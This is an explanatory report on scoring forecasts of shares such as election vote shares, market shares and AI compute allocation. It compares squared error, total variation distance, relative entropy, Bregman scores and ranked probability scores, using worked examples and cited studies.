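# Scoring forecasts of shares: how to judge AI and human predictions of elections, markets and compute allocation

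## Share outcomes, the forecasts people make of them, and what a score should do

People often forecast how a whole is divided. An election divides votes among parties, a market divides customers among firms, and an AI company divides its computing power among training new models, running experiments and answering users' requests. A forecast of such a division consists of several numbers that must add up to 100%. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator needs a score, which is a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. Recent statistical work mostly treats the score as a penalty, so that lower is better, and this report does the same.

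### Compositions

Statisticians call a list of non-negative shares that sum to 1 a *composition*, and each entry of the list a *part*. New Zealand's general election of November 2026 produced a composition with eight parts. Farrar (2026), in *2026 Final Results by type*, gives Labour 29.9% of the party vote, National 28.4%, the Greens 14.1%, ACT 10.5%, New Zealand First 9.6%, Opportunity 6.1%, Te Pāti Māori 0.6% and everyone else 0.9%. (These add up to 100.1%. Rounding does that, and an evaluator has to rescale the figures or find more decimals before scoring anything.)

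The set of all compositions with a given number of parts is the *simplex*. With two parts it is a line segment, because one share determines the other. With three it is a triangle whose corners are the cases where one part takes everything, and with four it is a solid tetrahedron. New Zealand's eight parts leave seven numbers free to vary, because the shares must add up to 100%. For the same reason, a forecast's errors add up to zero, so a forecaster who puts National two points too high must put the other parties two points too low in total.

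Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, separate complete compositions, whose parts make up the whole, from incomplete ones, whose list of parts could have been longer. They count voting results, brand shares and budgets among the usual complete cases. An official vote count with a line for "others" is complete, but a market table that covers only the five firms a research company tracks is not, and its shares depend on which firms the company chose. A compute budget can also be complete (for example, 25% for training runs, 40% for experiments and 35% for serving users), but outsiders seldom see the split and have to estimate it.

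### A share is not a probability

People easily mix up shares and probabilities. Both run from 0 to 1, and a list of each party's chances of coming first sums to 1 just as a list of vote shares does. But a party with an expected 40% of the vote does not thereby have a 40% chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster thinks four results equally likely for parties X, Y and Z:

| Result | X | Y | Z | First |
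|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 37% | 20% | X |
| 2 | 41% | 39% | 20% | X |
| 3 | 37% | 43% | 20% | Y |
| 4 | 39% | 37% | 24% | X |
| Average | 40% | 39% | 21% | |

X's expected share is 40%, its chance of coming first is 75%, and its chance of an outright majority is zero. The bottom row alone is not enough to calculate the 75%, because that chance also depends on how much the results vary.

In a two-party race, a simple formula converts a forecast of a candidate's share into a chance of winning. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the share follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the chance of winning is Φ((m − 50%)/s), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An expected share of 55% gives an 87% chance of winning if s is 4.4 points, 99% if s is 2 points, and 69% if s is 10 points.

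In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) paired a 55% vote share with an 87% chance of victory in an experiment with 4,151 Americans. On average, respondents who saw the vote share expected the candidate to take 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the chance of victory expected 64.6%. Among people who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, which suggests that they had mistaken it for a vote share.

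The two numbers can drift much further apart when there are many parties. Bauer, Bender and colleagues (2018), in *KOALA*, start from a poll of 1,995 Germans just before the federal election of 2013. It had the conservative Union at 40%, the Social Democrats at 26%, the Greens at 10%, the Left at 9%, the liberal FDP at 5%, the AfD at 4%, the Pirates at 2% and others at 4%. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the Union with its 40% was all but certain to come first. The FDP with its 5% had about an even chance of clearing the 5% threshold for entering parliament; at 4% that chance would have been near zero, and at 6% near 100%. Bauer and colleagues then simulated 10,000 elections from the poll. The Union and the FDP, with 45% of the vote between them, won a majority of seats in 2,633, a 26% chance. (On the night the FDP missed the threshold.)

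A question about who will win an election also needs to define "winning", because the party with the most votes may not have the most seats. Spain's People's Party came first in November 2026 with 32.54% of the vote (Xinhua, 2026, *Spain's right-wing parties win parliamentary majority as vote counting nears completion*), and it also led on seats. In New Zealand's 2026 election, Labour led the party vote by 29.88% to National's 28.35%, but National took 40 seats to Labour's 36 (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). A question about "the winner" there would have had two defensible answers unless it named the measure.

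### Three kinds of forecast

A forecaster can state a belief about shares in three forms. *Probabilities for first place* give each part's chance of having the largest share, such as 75% for X, 25% for Y and 0% for Z. A *point forecast* is a single composition, such as (40, 39, 21)%. A *distribution forecast* is a probability distribution over possible compositions. The forecaster can write it as a formula or supply sampled scenarios, like the four results in the table or the 10,000 simulated German elections.

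Anyone with a distribution forecast can derive the probability that X finishes first by counting the scenarios in which X leads, and a point forecast by averaging all the scenarios. Neither of these is enough to recover the distribution. Two forecasters may both predict (40, 39, 21)%, one expecting to be off by one point and the other by ten, and any score for point forecasts will rate them equally. Probabilities of finishing first omit the margins, so a 75% chance for X could describe either a close race with reliable polls or a comfortable lead in unreliable ones.

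### Proper and consistent scores

A score is *proper* if forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the average penalty on a forecaster who reports the distribution P when outcomes really come from Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if every report other than the honest one does worse on average.

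Suppose a forecaster believes that X has a 75% chance of coming first. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the result, which counts as 1 if X comes first and 0 if not. Reporting 75% has an expected penalty of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or 0.1875, while reporting either 100% or 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. If the score were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be 0.375 for reporting 75% and only 0.25 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would do better by claiming certainty. Ranking forecasters by the absolute difference would therefore favour those who exaggerate.

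A score can be proper and still ignore part of a forecast. One example is squared error applied to the mean of a forecast distribution. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecast evaluation library scoringrules, states that scores built this way are proper but generally not strictly proper. Squared error on the mean doesn't penalize a forecaster for misjudging the uncertainty, however badly.

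Point forecasts need a different criterion, because a single composition only summarizes a belief and there are several summaries to choose from. A score is *consistent* for a summary, such as the mean or the median, if forecasters do best in expectation by reporting that summary. Suppose that a small party will get 2% of the vote with probability 60%, and 7% with probability 40%. The mean is 4% and the median is 2%. The expected squared error is 6 for a forecast of 4% and 10 for a forecast of 2%, while the expected absolute error is 2.4 for a forecast of 4% and 2.0 for a forecast of 2%. This is because squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. The average of several compositions is always a composition, but medians taken part by part need not sum to 100%. For the four results in the table, the medians are 40%, 38% and 20%, which sum to 98%.

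A score can rank forecasters misleadingly when they report a different summary from the one it rewards, such as a mean instead of a median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process behind the data and reported the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, however, the pessimist beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The mean was the wrong summary for that score, and reporting the median would have lowered the statistician's error to 0.86. Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters in advance either the score or the summary that the evaluator wants.

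### Three tests of a score

Propriety and consistency concern whether a score rewards honest forecasts. Ranking forecasters requires more than that, and three tests seem to cover most of what can go wrong.

A score passes the *honest-report test* if the honest report has the best expected score. A score for distributions must therefore be proper, and a score for point forecasts must be consistent with the summary the evaluator requested. The rules of the whole contest must pass the test too. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) uses World Cup prediction tournaments at the University of York to explain how a winner-takes-all prize removes the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates. Near the end, people in second or third place have a better chance of winning if they submit bolder probabilities than they believe.

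To pass the *few-questions test*, a score should put a better-informed forecaster ahead after few questions. Propriety guarantees this only on average, and it can take many questions. MacKay takes yes-or-no events with a true probability of 50%, one forecaster who knows it, and a rival who is always ten percentage points off. The rival's expected Brier penalty is worse by 0.01 per event, but luck moves the gap between them by about 0.1 per event. The rival still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. Forecasters of similar skill are much harder to tell apart. In the simulations of *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to have an 80% chance of telling the agents from the market consensus.

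National elections come only every few years, so a score for forecasts of vote shares needs to draw as much information as it can from each one. Shares carry more information than a yes-or-no result. A score that counts only who finished first treats X leading by 43 to 37 and X leading by 39 to 37 as the same event. Proper scores differ in how much of the extra information they use. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested common proper scores on 19 kinds of forecasting error, using 30 outcomes. They sized each error so that the log score, which depends on the probability density the forecaster gave to what happened, would detect it 80% of the time. The continuous ranked probability score, computed for each variable and then averaged, detected wrong correlations between variables at most 8 or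 9 times in 100, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Their variables were not shares, but shares must sum to 100%, so one can rise only if others fall, and the averaged score probably misses errors in how shares move together too.

The *arbitrary-choices test* requires that a ranking not depend on choices unrelated to skill, such as the order of the parts or the treatment of zeros. Parties have no natural order, yet some scores add up shares cumulatively along a list, so reordering the list can change their values. A score that takes the logarithm of a forecast share becomes infinite if the forecast was 0% and the party got any votes. An evaluator can replace the zero with 0.1% or 0.01%, but the ranking may depend on which. Zeros can be common, making up 47.6% of the entries in Greenacre and Erb's data on how 980 people in the UK divided a day among 14 activities. Firth and Sammut (2023),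 in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, give stability with zero and near-zero values as one reason to work with percentages directly instead of with logarithms of ratios.

Shares also depend on what is counted as "other". Forsa, which ran the German poll, counted the AfD under "Others" until April 2013, when it began reporting the party separately. Leaving parties out altogether has a larger effect. In Xinhua's figures for Spain, the top three parties have 32.54%, 28.87% and 16.08%. If the rest are dropped and these shares are rescaled to 100%, the People's Party rises to 42% with the same number of votes. The ratio between first and second place is 1.13 either way, which is why some statisticians prefer to work with ratios. Greenacre and Erb reply that this concern applies to incomplete compositions, and that ratios aren't needed for this purpose when the list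 is exhaustive and subsets of it are of no interest. For elections, that seems right about dropping parties but less convincing about merging them, since somebody always has to decide which parties to count as "other".

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. MacKay gives the example of an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they favour different forecasts. The Brier score favours the first because that forecast spreads the remaining probability more evenly, while the log score favours the second because the score counts only the probability given to the actual result.

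### Forecasts A and B

The same problem arises for shares in this invented election, which serves as the example for each score below. Four parties compete, and two people have each made a point forecast.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 45% | 35% | 18% | 2% |
| Forecast A | 40% | 39% | 19% | 2% |
| Forecast B | 45% | 35% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

Forecast A gets the smallest party exactly right but misses the two largest by five and four points, so it predicts a one-point lead where the actual lead was ten. Forecast B gets the two largest parties exactly right but gives the smallest only a quarter of its actual share. B's worst miss is 1.5 points, or a factor of four when measured as a ratio.

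Real elections produce both kinds of error at once. New Zealand's 2023 result, used as a forecast for 2026, would have put National 9.7 points too high, at about 1.3 times its actual share, and Te Pāti Māori only 2.4 points too high, but at five times its actual share. A coalition negotiator would care more about the error on National, while someone deciding whether Te Pāti Māori is still viable would care more about the error on that party. Scores will differ on A and B for much the same reason.

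## Percentage-point errors and relative entropy

Most people check a forecast of shares by subtracting it from the result. Three common scores add up these differences in some form, while relative entropy uses ratios. In the table, yᵢ is the actual share of part i, pᵢ is its forecast share, K is the number of parts, Σ is a sum over all parts, abs is the absolute value, and log is the natural logarithm. The last two columns score forecasts A (40, 39, 19, 2)% and B (45, 35, 19.5, 0.5)% against the outcome (45, 35, 18, 2)%.

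| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² | 0.0042 | 0.00045 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/K) Σ abs(yᵢ − pᵢ) | 2.5 points | 0.75 points |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(yᵢ − pᵢ) | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Relative entropy | Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ/pᵢ) | 0.0054 | 0.0133 |

The total variation distance is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of the vote that the forecast assigns to the wrong parties. A gives Parties 2 and 3 a combined five points too many, which come out of Party 1, and halving the sum of the absolute errors counts those points once. The distance also equals one minus the overlap Σ min(yᵢ, pᵢ), which for A is 40 + 35 + 18 + 2 = 95%. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) uses this identity in work on combining people's proposals for dividing a budget.

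Polling research usually averages absolute errors instead. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election polling errors across time and space*, take the absolute difference between a party's share in the polls and its share on election day. The University of Southampton (2018), summarizing their study of more than 30,000 national polls from 351 general elections, puts the average error in the 1940s and 1950s at 2.1 points. Such averages depend on how many parties are listed. Suppose Party 4 were eleven tiny parties combined, and A forecast each of their shares correctly. Listing them separately would cut A's mean absolute error from 2.5 points to 0.7, though A would still have misplaced 5% of the vote. This doesn't affect rankings within one election, where all forecasts use the same list, but it makes errors in countries with many parties look smaller in an average over several countries.

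### Why relative entropy puts A ahead

The individual terms yᵢ log(yᵢ/pᵢ) are hard to interpret because they are negative wherever the forecast is too high. Adding pᵢ − yᵢ to each term leaves the total unchanged, since the forecast shares and the actual shares each sum to 1. It also makes each term zero when the forecast is exact, and positive otherwise.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Total |
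|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0054 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

B misses Parties 3 and 4 by the same 1.5 points, but the miss on Party 4 adds about 21 times as much to the relative entropy. For small errors each term is roughly (yᵢ − pᵢ)²/(2yᵢ), the squared error divided by twice the party's share. Party 4 is a ninth the size of Party 3, which accounts for a factor of nine. The rest arises because the approximation is inaccurate for a forecast as far below 2% as 0.5%, since the logarithmic penalty rises steeply as a forecast approaches zero. Overestimating Party 4 by 1.5 points, at 3.5%, would have added only 0.0038.

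B's rank therefore depends on its forecast for one tiny party. If B had forecast 1% for Party 4, taking the difference from Party 3, its relative entropy would have been 0.0041 and B would have beaten A. Its relative entropy would have been 0.042 with a forecast of 0.1%, 0.087 with 0.01%, and infinite with zero, but in all these cases the total variation distance would have been at most 2 points. A forecaster can lose a contest by rounding 0.4% down to zero in a table of whole percentages.

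Economists around Henri Theil ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they used relative entropy to score forecasts of shares and called it "information inaccuracy". Tilanus and Theil (1965), in *The Information Approach to the Evaluation of Input-Output Forecasts*, applied it to the mix of inputs that an industry buys. Uribe, de Leeuw and Theil (1965), in *The Information Approach to the Prediction of Interregional Trade Flows*, applied it to world trade among eight regions. Japan was a separate region in their data, but one group of Common Market countries had exported nothing to Japan in 1938 and something in later years. A forecast based on 1938 would have scored infinity, so they moved Japan into "rest of the world".

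Merging parts in this way never raises a forecast's relative entropy. *The Information Value of Demand Equations and Predictions* (Theil and Mnookin, 1965) shows this for combining all the parts but one, and it holds for any other merger too. Relative entropy stays the same only if the forecast had the right proportions within the merged group. Combining Parties 3 and 4 gives them a joint share of 20% in both the outcome and B's forecast, so B's relative entropy falls from 0.0133 to zero while A's stays at 0.0054. Which forecast scores better on relative entropy therefore depends on whether Party 4 is listed separately. Squared error can rise or fall when parts are merged. For example, combining Parties 2 and 3, both of which A overestimated, raises A's squared error from 0.0042 to 0.0050.

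Theil and Mnookin forecast how Dutch households divided their spending among food, "vice" (pleasure goods), durables and everything else, and their results also give a sense of scale. Assuming no change from the previous year gave an average relative entropy of 0.0004 before the Second World War and 0.0006 after it. Assuming that 1948 would look like 1939 gave 0.0061, so A's 0.0054 is nearly as large as the error from ignoring the war. A demand model given the true changes in income and prices halved the prewar and postwar figures, but with simple forecasts of income and prices it was scarcely better than assuming no change.

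### Scores that reward the mean

Squared error and relative entropy rank A and B differently, but they ask forecasters for the same summary of their beliefs. Both belong to the *Bregman* family. To build a Bregman score, choose a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function φ of the shares and draw the flat plane that touches it at the forecast p. The penalty is the height of φ above that plane at the outcome y:

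D(y, p) = φ(y) − φ(p) − ∇φ(p)·(y − p)

Here ∇φ(p) is the slope of φ at p. The formula gives squared error when φ is the sum of the squared shares and relative entropy when φ is Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives the Brier and log scores for probabilities from essentially the same two functions.

Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the best report is the mean. Let Y be the uncertain outcome and m its mean. The expected penalty for reporting p is

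E[φ(Y)] − φ(p) − ∇φ(p)·(m − p)

because Y enters the last term linearly, so that only its mean survives the averaging. For a report of m the last term vanishes and the expected penalty is E[φ(Y)] − φ(m). Subtracting one from the other leaves φ(m) − φ(p) − ∇φ(p)·(m − p), which is D(m, p). That is positive unless p equals m. A forecaster who reports something other than the mean therefore pays exactly D(m, p) extra on average, whatever the shape of the uncertainty.

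The converse also holds. Gneiting cites a theorem by Savage that, for a single number, every sufficiently smooth score consistent for the mean has the Bregman form, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the equivalent for lists of numbers. Pfau shows that swapping the score's two arguments changes the best report. For relative entropy, the best report becomes the log-ratio centre, a rescaled geometric mean.

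An evaluator who wants the mean can still choose how heavily to weigh small parts, since the curvature of φ sets the penalty for a small miss. The curvature is constant for squares, but for x log x it is 1/x, which grows without limit near zero. The sum of each share raised to the power 1.5 falls in between. On that score A gets 0.0025 and B gets 0.0011, so B is ahead again. If B had forecast zero for Party 4, its score would still be finite, at 0.0032, slightly worse than A's. I know of no strong argument for 1.5 over 1.4 or 1.6, and an evaluator who picks the exponent after seeing the forecasts can choose which forecast wins.

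Two examples with a small party show which forecasts the scores reward. In the first, the party is equally likely to get 1% or 9% of the vote. In the second, it has a 60% chance of withdrawing before the vote and will otherwise get 10%. The table gives the expected scores when all the other parties are grouped as "everyone else".

| Case | Report for the party | Squared error | Relative entropy | Total variation distance |
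|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 9% | 1% | 0.0064 | 0.061 | 4 points |
| | 5% | 0.0032 | 0.019 | 4 points |
| | 9% | 0.0064 | 0.031 | 4 points |
| 0% or 10% | 0% | 0.0080 | infinite | 4 points |
| | 4% | 0.0048 | 0.038 | 4.8 points |

Expected squared error and expected relative entropy are lowest when the forecaster reports the mean, which is 4% in the withdrawal case and 5% in the other. Expected total variation distance is lowest at the median, which is zero in the withdrawal case. In the other case, it is the same for every report from 1% to 9%.

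Evaluators often take the square root of squared error to get back to percentage points. They should do this only after averaging over elections. With two parts, the square root of a single election's squared error is proportional to the absolute error, so taking the root for each election separately turns a score that rewards forecasting the mean into one that rewards forecasting the median. The best forecast for the withdrawing party would then be zero again.

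### Absolute error and equal quantiles

With more than two parts, a forecaster can't just report the median of each part, because the medians may not sum to 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) notes the same obstacle for voting rules that take a median in each coordinate. The best report under absolute error instead solves an old problem in inventory management. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem to score forecasts of hospital admissions. A planner divides a fixed stock of a medical resource among regions before knowing the need, and wants to minimize the total shortage, Σ max(0, yᵢ − pᵢ), where region i receives pᵢ and needs yᵢ. When supply and need both sum to 1, the total shortage is the total variation distance.

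If the planner moves a tiny amount ε of the stock from region i to region j, the expected shortage in region i rises by ε P(Yᵢ > pᵢ), because the loss matters only if the region's need exceeds its allocation. The expected shortage in region j falls by ε P(Yⱼ > pⱼ). If those probabilities differ, moving stock to the region with the higher one lowers the expected total. At the best allocation they must therefore be equal, so every region gets the same quantile of its own distribution, and the constraint that the allocations sum to 1 determines which quantile. The exception is a region that gets nothing, because the planner can't take stock away from it. Its probability of needing any stock only has to be no higher than the probability the others share.

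In the earlier example with parties X, Y and Z, the forecast (41, 39, 20)% has the lowest expected total variation distance, at 2.5 points against 2.75 for the mean. The conventional medians summed to only 98%, but any share from 39% to 41% is a median for X, and any share from 37% to 39% is a median for Y. Taking the top of both ranges brings the total to 100%. In general, the common quantile moves above or below the median so that the shares sum to 100%. Gerding and colleagues point out that the common quantile may not be unique when outcomes pile up on particular values, as they do here.

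Zero is the right report for the party that may withdraw because of the exception for parts with nothing. For example, the party might have a 60% chance of withdrawing, with X and Y splitting the vote 55 to 45 if it withdraws and 50 to 40 if it stays. The report (55, 45, 0)% then has an expected distance of 4 points, compared with 4.8 for the mean, (53, 43, 4)%. Absolute error therefore rewards the forecaster for describing the likelier scenario and ignoring the other.

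Under absolute error, the best report can depend on how the evaluator groups the parts. Suppose five fringe parties each have an independent 20% chance of getting onto the ballot and taking 2%. If the evaluator lists them separately, each will probably get zero, so with the larger parties near their medians, the best report gives all five nothing. If the evaluator puts them on one line, the chance that at least one stands is 67%, and the best report for the line is 2%, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. Under squared error or relative entropy, the best report would be 0.4% for each party, the same total as the 2% for the combined line.

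Percentage errors, which divide the absolute error by the outcome, give more weight to errors on small parts, but they reward low forecasts because overshooting a small outcome produces a very large percentage. For the party that is equally likely to get 1% or 9%, the expected percentage error is 44% for a report of 1% and 222% for a report of 5%. In three of the four surveys of companies and other organizations that Gneiting collected, absolute percentage error was the most common measure, used by 44% to 52% of respondents.

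### Relative entropy and a sample of votes

The case for relative entropy comes from sampling. Pick n ballots at random and count them. If the forecast p were the true division of the vote, the probability of counts in the proportions y would follow the multinomial formula, which multiplies together pᵢ raised to the power nyᵢ for each party and then multiplies by a factor that doesn't involve p. Taking logarithms gives

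log probability = (a term without p) − n × relative entropy

*Power Transformations of Relative Count Data as a Shrinkage Problem* (2022) states this as an exact identity. Ranking forecasts by relative entropy is therefore the same as ranking them by how probable they make the sample. A hundred ballots that split 45, 35, 18 and 2 are 2.2 times as probable under A as under B. A thousand ballots in the same proportions are about 2,800 times as probable, mostly because B implies around five ballots for Party 4 and the sample has 20. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (2014) presents this link as the way to understand relative entropy, since the formula alone gives little intuition.

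A score for probabilities can also apply to shares, because Party 4's 2% is the chance that a ballot drawn at random is for Party 4. Relative entropy is the average log score over all the ballots, minus the lowest average any forecast could have achieved.

However, random sampling is a poor model of forecasting error. With ten million ballots, it would make an error of even a tenth of a point on a large party almost impossible, yet polls miss by about two points. Forecasts go wrong because opinion shifts or turnout differs from what everyone expected, which affects many ballots at once. The identity therefore justifies the shape of the penalty, but not multiplying it by n, the number of ballots. If an evaluator did that when combining elections, a country with 100 million voters would count a hundred times as much as one with a million.

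### When a point counts the same everywhere

Gerding and colleagues assume that a unit of unmet need does equal harm in every region. Where that is true, total variation distance is the right score, and an error of one percentage point matters as much in a small share as in a large one. The same applies to an AI company that assigns its chips according to a forecast, if a point of idle capacity does as much harm in training as in serving users. In Gerding and colleagues' test on American hospital admissions during the Omicron wave, they divided a stock of 15,000 units among the states according to each model's forecasts. Over 13 weeks, the ensemble of models had the lowest average avoidable shortage, at 389 units. Dividing the stock by population left an average of 464, and no individual model did better. The model that ranked first on a general-purpose accuracy score came fourth among the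 models on avoidable shortage.

Proportional elections come close to meeting the same condition, since a point of the vote is worth roughly the same number of seats to any party in parliament. The condition fails when parties need a minimum share of the vote to enter. In 2013, the FDP would have won no seats with 4.5% of the vote and several dozen with 5.5%, while a point either way would have changed little for the Union. None of the four scores accounts for this, so an evaluator who cares which parties get into parliament should ask separately for each party's probability of entering.

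Equal treatment is also questionable when the purpose is to detect skill. In a random sample of 1,000 voters, chance alone typically moves a 45% party's share by about 1.6 points and a 2% party's by about 0.4. A miss of 1.5 points is therefore ordinary for the large party but more than three times the typical error for the small one. Squared error penalizes both misses equally, so luck with the large parties can hide skill on the small ones. Relative entropy adjusts for party size in the same proportion as sampling noise does, which helps if real forecast errors shrink with size in the same way. If small parties surprise forecasters more than sampling would suggest, one of them can determine the result, as it does for B.

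Measures of poll accuracy involve the same choice of weights. Arzheimer and Evans's *A New Multinomial Accuracy Measure for Polling Bias* extends a two-party index by comparing each party's odds in the poll with its odds in the result, and it gives both an unweighted and a weighted average over the parties. With equal weights, the average absolute logarithm of these odds ratios over the four parties is 0.11 for A and 0.38 for B, so A scores better. Weighting the parties by their share of the vote changes the averages to 0.16 for A and 0.05 for B, which puts B ahead.

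## Ranked probability scores and the need for an order

None of the scores described so far depends on the order of the parts. The ranked probability score (RPS), which Epstein introduced in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories, does, because it compares running totals along the list. It can score probabilities for ranges of a single party's share, such as 20–25% and 25–30%, or a composition whose parts have a natural order, such as the age groups of a product's users. It can also be computed for parties or firms, but these have no natural order, so the score then depends on how the table is sorted.

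### Probabilities for ranges of one share

Suppose two forecasters predict a party's vote share by assigning probabilities to five ranges, and the result falls in the middle one, 30–35%. Both gave that range a 50% chance. The "clustered" forecast put the rest on the two neighbouring ranges, and the "scattered" forecast put it on the two outermost ones.

| | 20–25% | 25–30% | 30–35% | 35–40% | 40–45% |
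|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Running totals:* | | | | | |
| Clustered | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Scattered | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The log score is −log(0.5), or 0.69, for both forecasts. With several categories, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all of them, which gives both forecasts 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. The RPS applies the same squares to the running totals:

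RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Dₖ)²

Here Pₖ is the total forecast probability of the first k ranges, and Dₖ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 otherwise. For the clustered forecast, Pₖ differs from Dₖ by 0.25 at two values of k, so the RPS is 0.125. For the scattered forecast, it differs by 0.25 at four values, so the RPS is 0.25.

Each running total is the forecast probability of a yes-or-no event, such as the party getting less than 25%. The RPS is the sum of the Brier scores for those events. It is strictly proper because each Brier score is, and because the running totals determine the probability of every range. With only two ranges there is only one such event, so the RPS reduces to the Brier score, as Machete (2012) notes in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*.

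Many evaluators divide the sum by the number of boundaries between ranges, so that a question with nine ranges doesn't outweigh one with three. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe this version for a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Of the 76 questions they analysed, 21% had ordered answers.

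Before the Saxony-Anhalt state election of September 2026, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open posted a question of this kind about the far-right AfD, *What percentage of the party list vote will the Alternative for Germany* (2025), with nine ranges to choose from. The AfD took 43.8%, according to RTL's *Vorläufiges Endergebnis* (2026). The table scores one set of probabilities that the crowd gave while the question was open.

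| Boundary | Crowd's chance of a result below it | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 9% | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 30% | 18% | 0 | 0.0324 |
| 35% | 41% | 0 | 0.1681 |
| 40% | 73% | 0 | 0.5329 |
| 45% | 93% | 1 | 0.0049 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 55% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The RPS is 0.75, mostly because the crowd gave the AfD a 73% chance of finishing below 40%. A forecast that gave each of the nine ranges the same probability would have scored 0.85.

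### Should near misses earn credit?

The RPS is *sensitive to distance*, meaning that it penalizes probability placed close to the outcome less than probability placed far from it. The opposite view is that a score should be *local*, using only the probability given to what happened. MacKay points out that the log score is the only proper score with this property when there are more than two outcomes, and asks how anyone can presume to score probabilities of things that did not happen.

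Much of the argument has been about football. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that match results are ordered, because one away goal turns a narrow home win into a draw and a second turns it into an away win. They reviewed nine earlier studies of football forecasts and found that none had used a score that takes account of this. They then made up five matches, each with two forecasts, and said which forecast should score better. The RPS favoured their preferred forecast in all five, which none of the earlier scores did. In the most controversial match, which ends in a home win, one forecast gives 50% to a home win, 45% to a draw and 5% to an away win. The other gives 55%, 10% and 35%. The Brier and log scores favour the second forecast, which gave the home win a higher probability. The RPS, divided by the number of boundaries, favours the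 first, by 0.126 to 0.163 (lower is better). Constantinou and Fenton defend this result with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the away team won't win, and who would have been better served by the forecast that gave an away win only 5%.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that a single result cannot show which forecast was better. Suppose a home win has a 90% chance and a draw 10%. A forecaster who gives those probabilities is better than one who calls the home win certain, but the overconfident forecaster will score better nine times out of ten. A gambler interested in away wins should score the away-win probabilities separately. Wheatcroft also argues that a home win reveals little or nothing about whether the draw deserved more probability than the away win, so a score has no basis for rewarding a forecast that favoured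 one over the other.

Wheatcroft then ran two simulation experiments. In both, a "perfect" forecaster reports the distribution that generates each result and an "imperfect" forecaster reports a different one. Wheatcroft counted how often each score gave the perfect forecaster the better average after n matches.

The first experiment used pairs of forecasts from Constantinou and Fenton's five matches. For each pair, Wheatcroft drew every result from one of the two forecasts, chosen at random, and the imperfect forecaster always reported the other. Except in very short series, the log score did at least as well as the Brier score and the RPS. The RPS did clearly worse than both on one pair. Both forecasts in that pair give a home win 60%, but one gives 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, while the other reverses those two numbers. Since a home win is equally likely under either forecast,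 it is no evidence about which is right, and the log and Brier scores rate the two forecasts equally when it happens. The RPS favours the forecast with more probability on the draw, by 0.04 each time. Since 60% of matches end in a home win, this adds a lot of noise. The means and variances of the score differences imply that the RPS needs about 1.6 times as many matches as the other two scores to be equally reliable.

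In a more realistic second experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches into probabilities. For each simulated match, the probabilities from one real match served as the truth and generated the result, and those from another, similar match served as the imperfect forecast. Wheatcroft limited the average difference between the two sets of probabilities to 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points. At the two smallest limits, the log score picked the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two larger limits, the log score generally still did best, and the Brier score and the RPS usually did not differ significantly.

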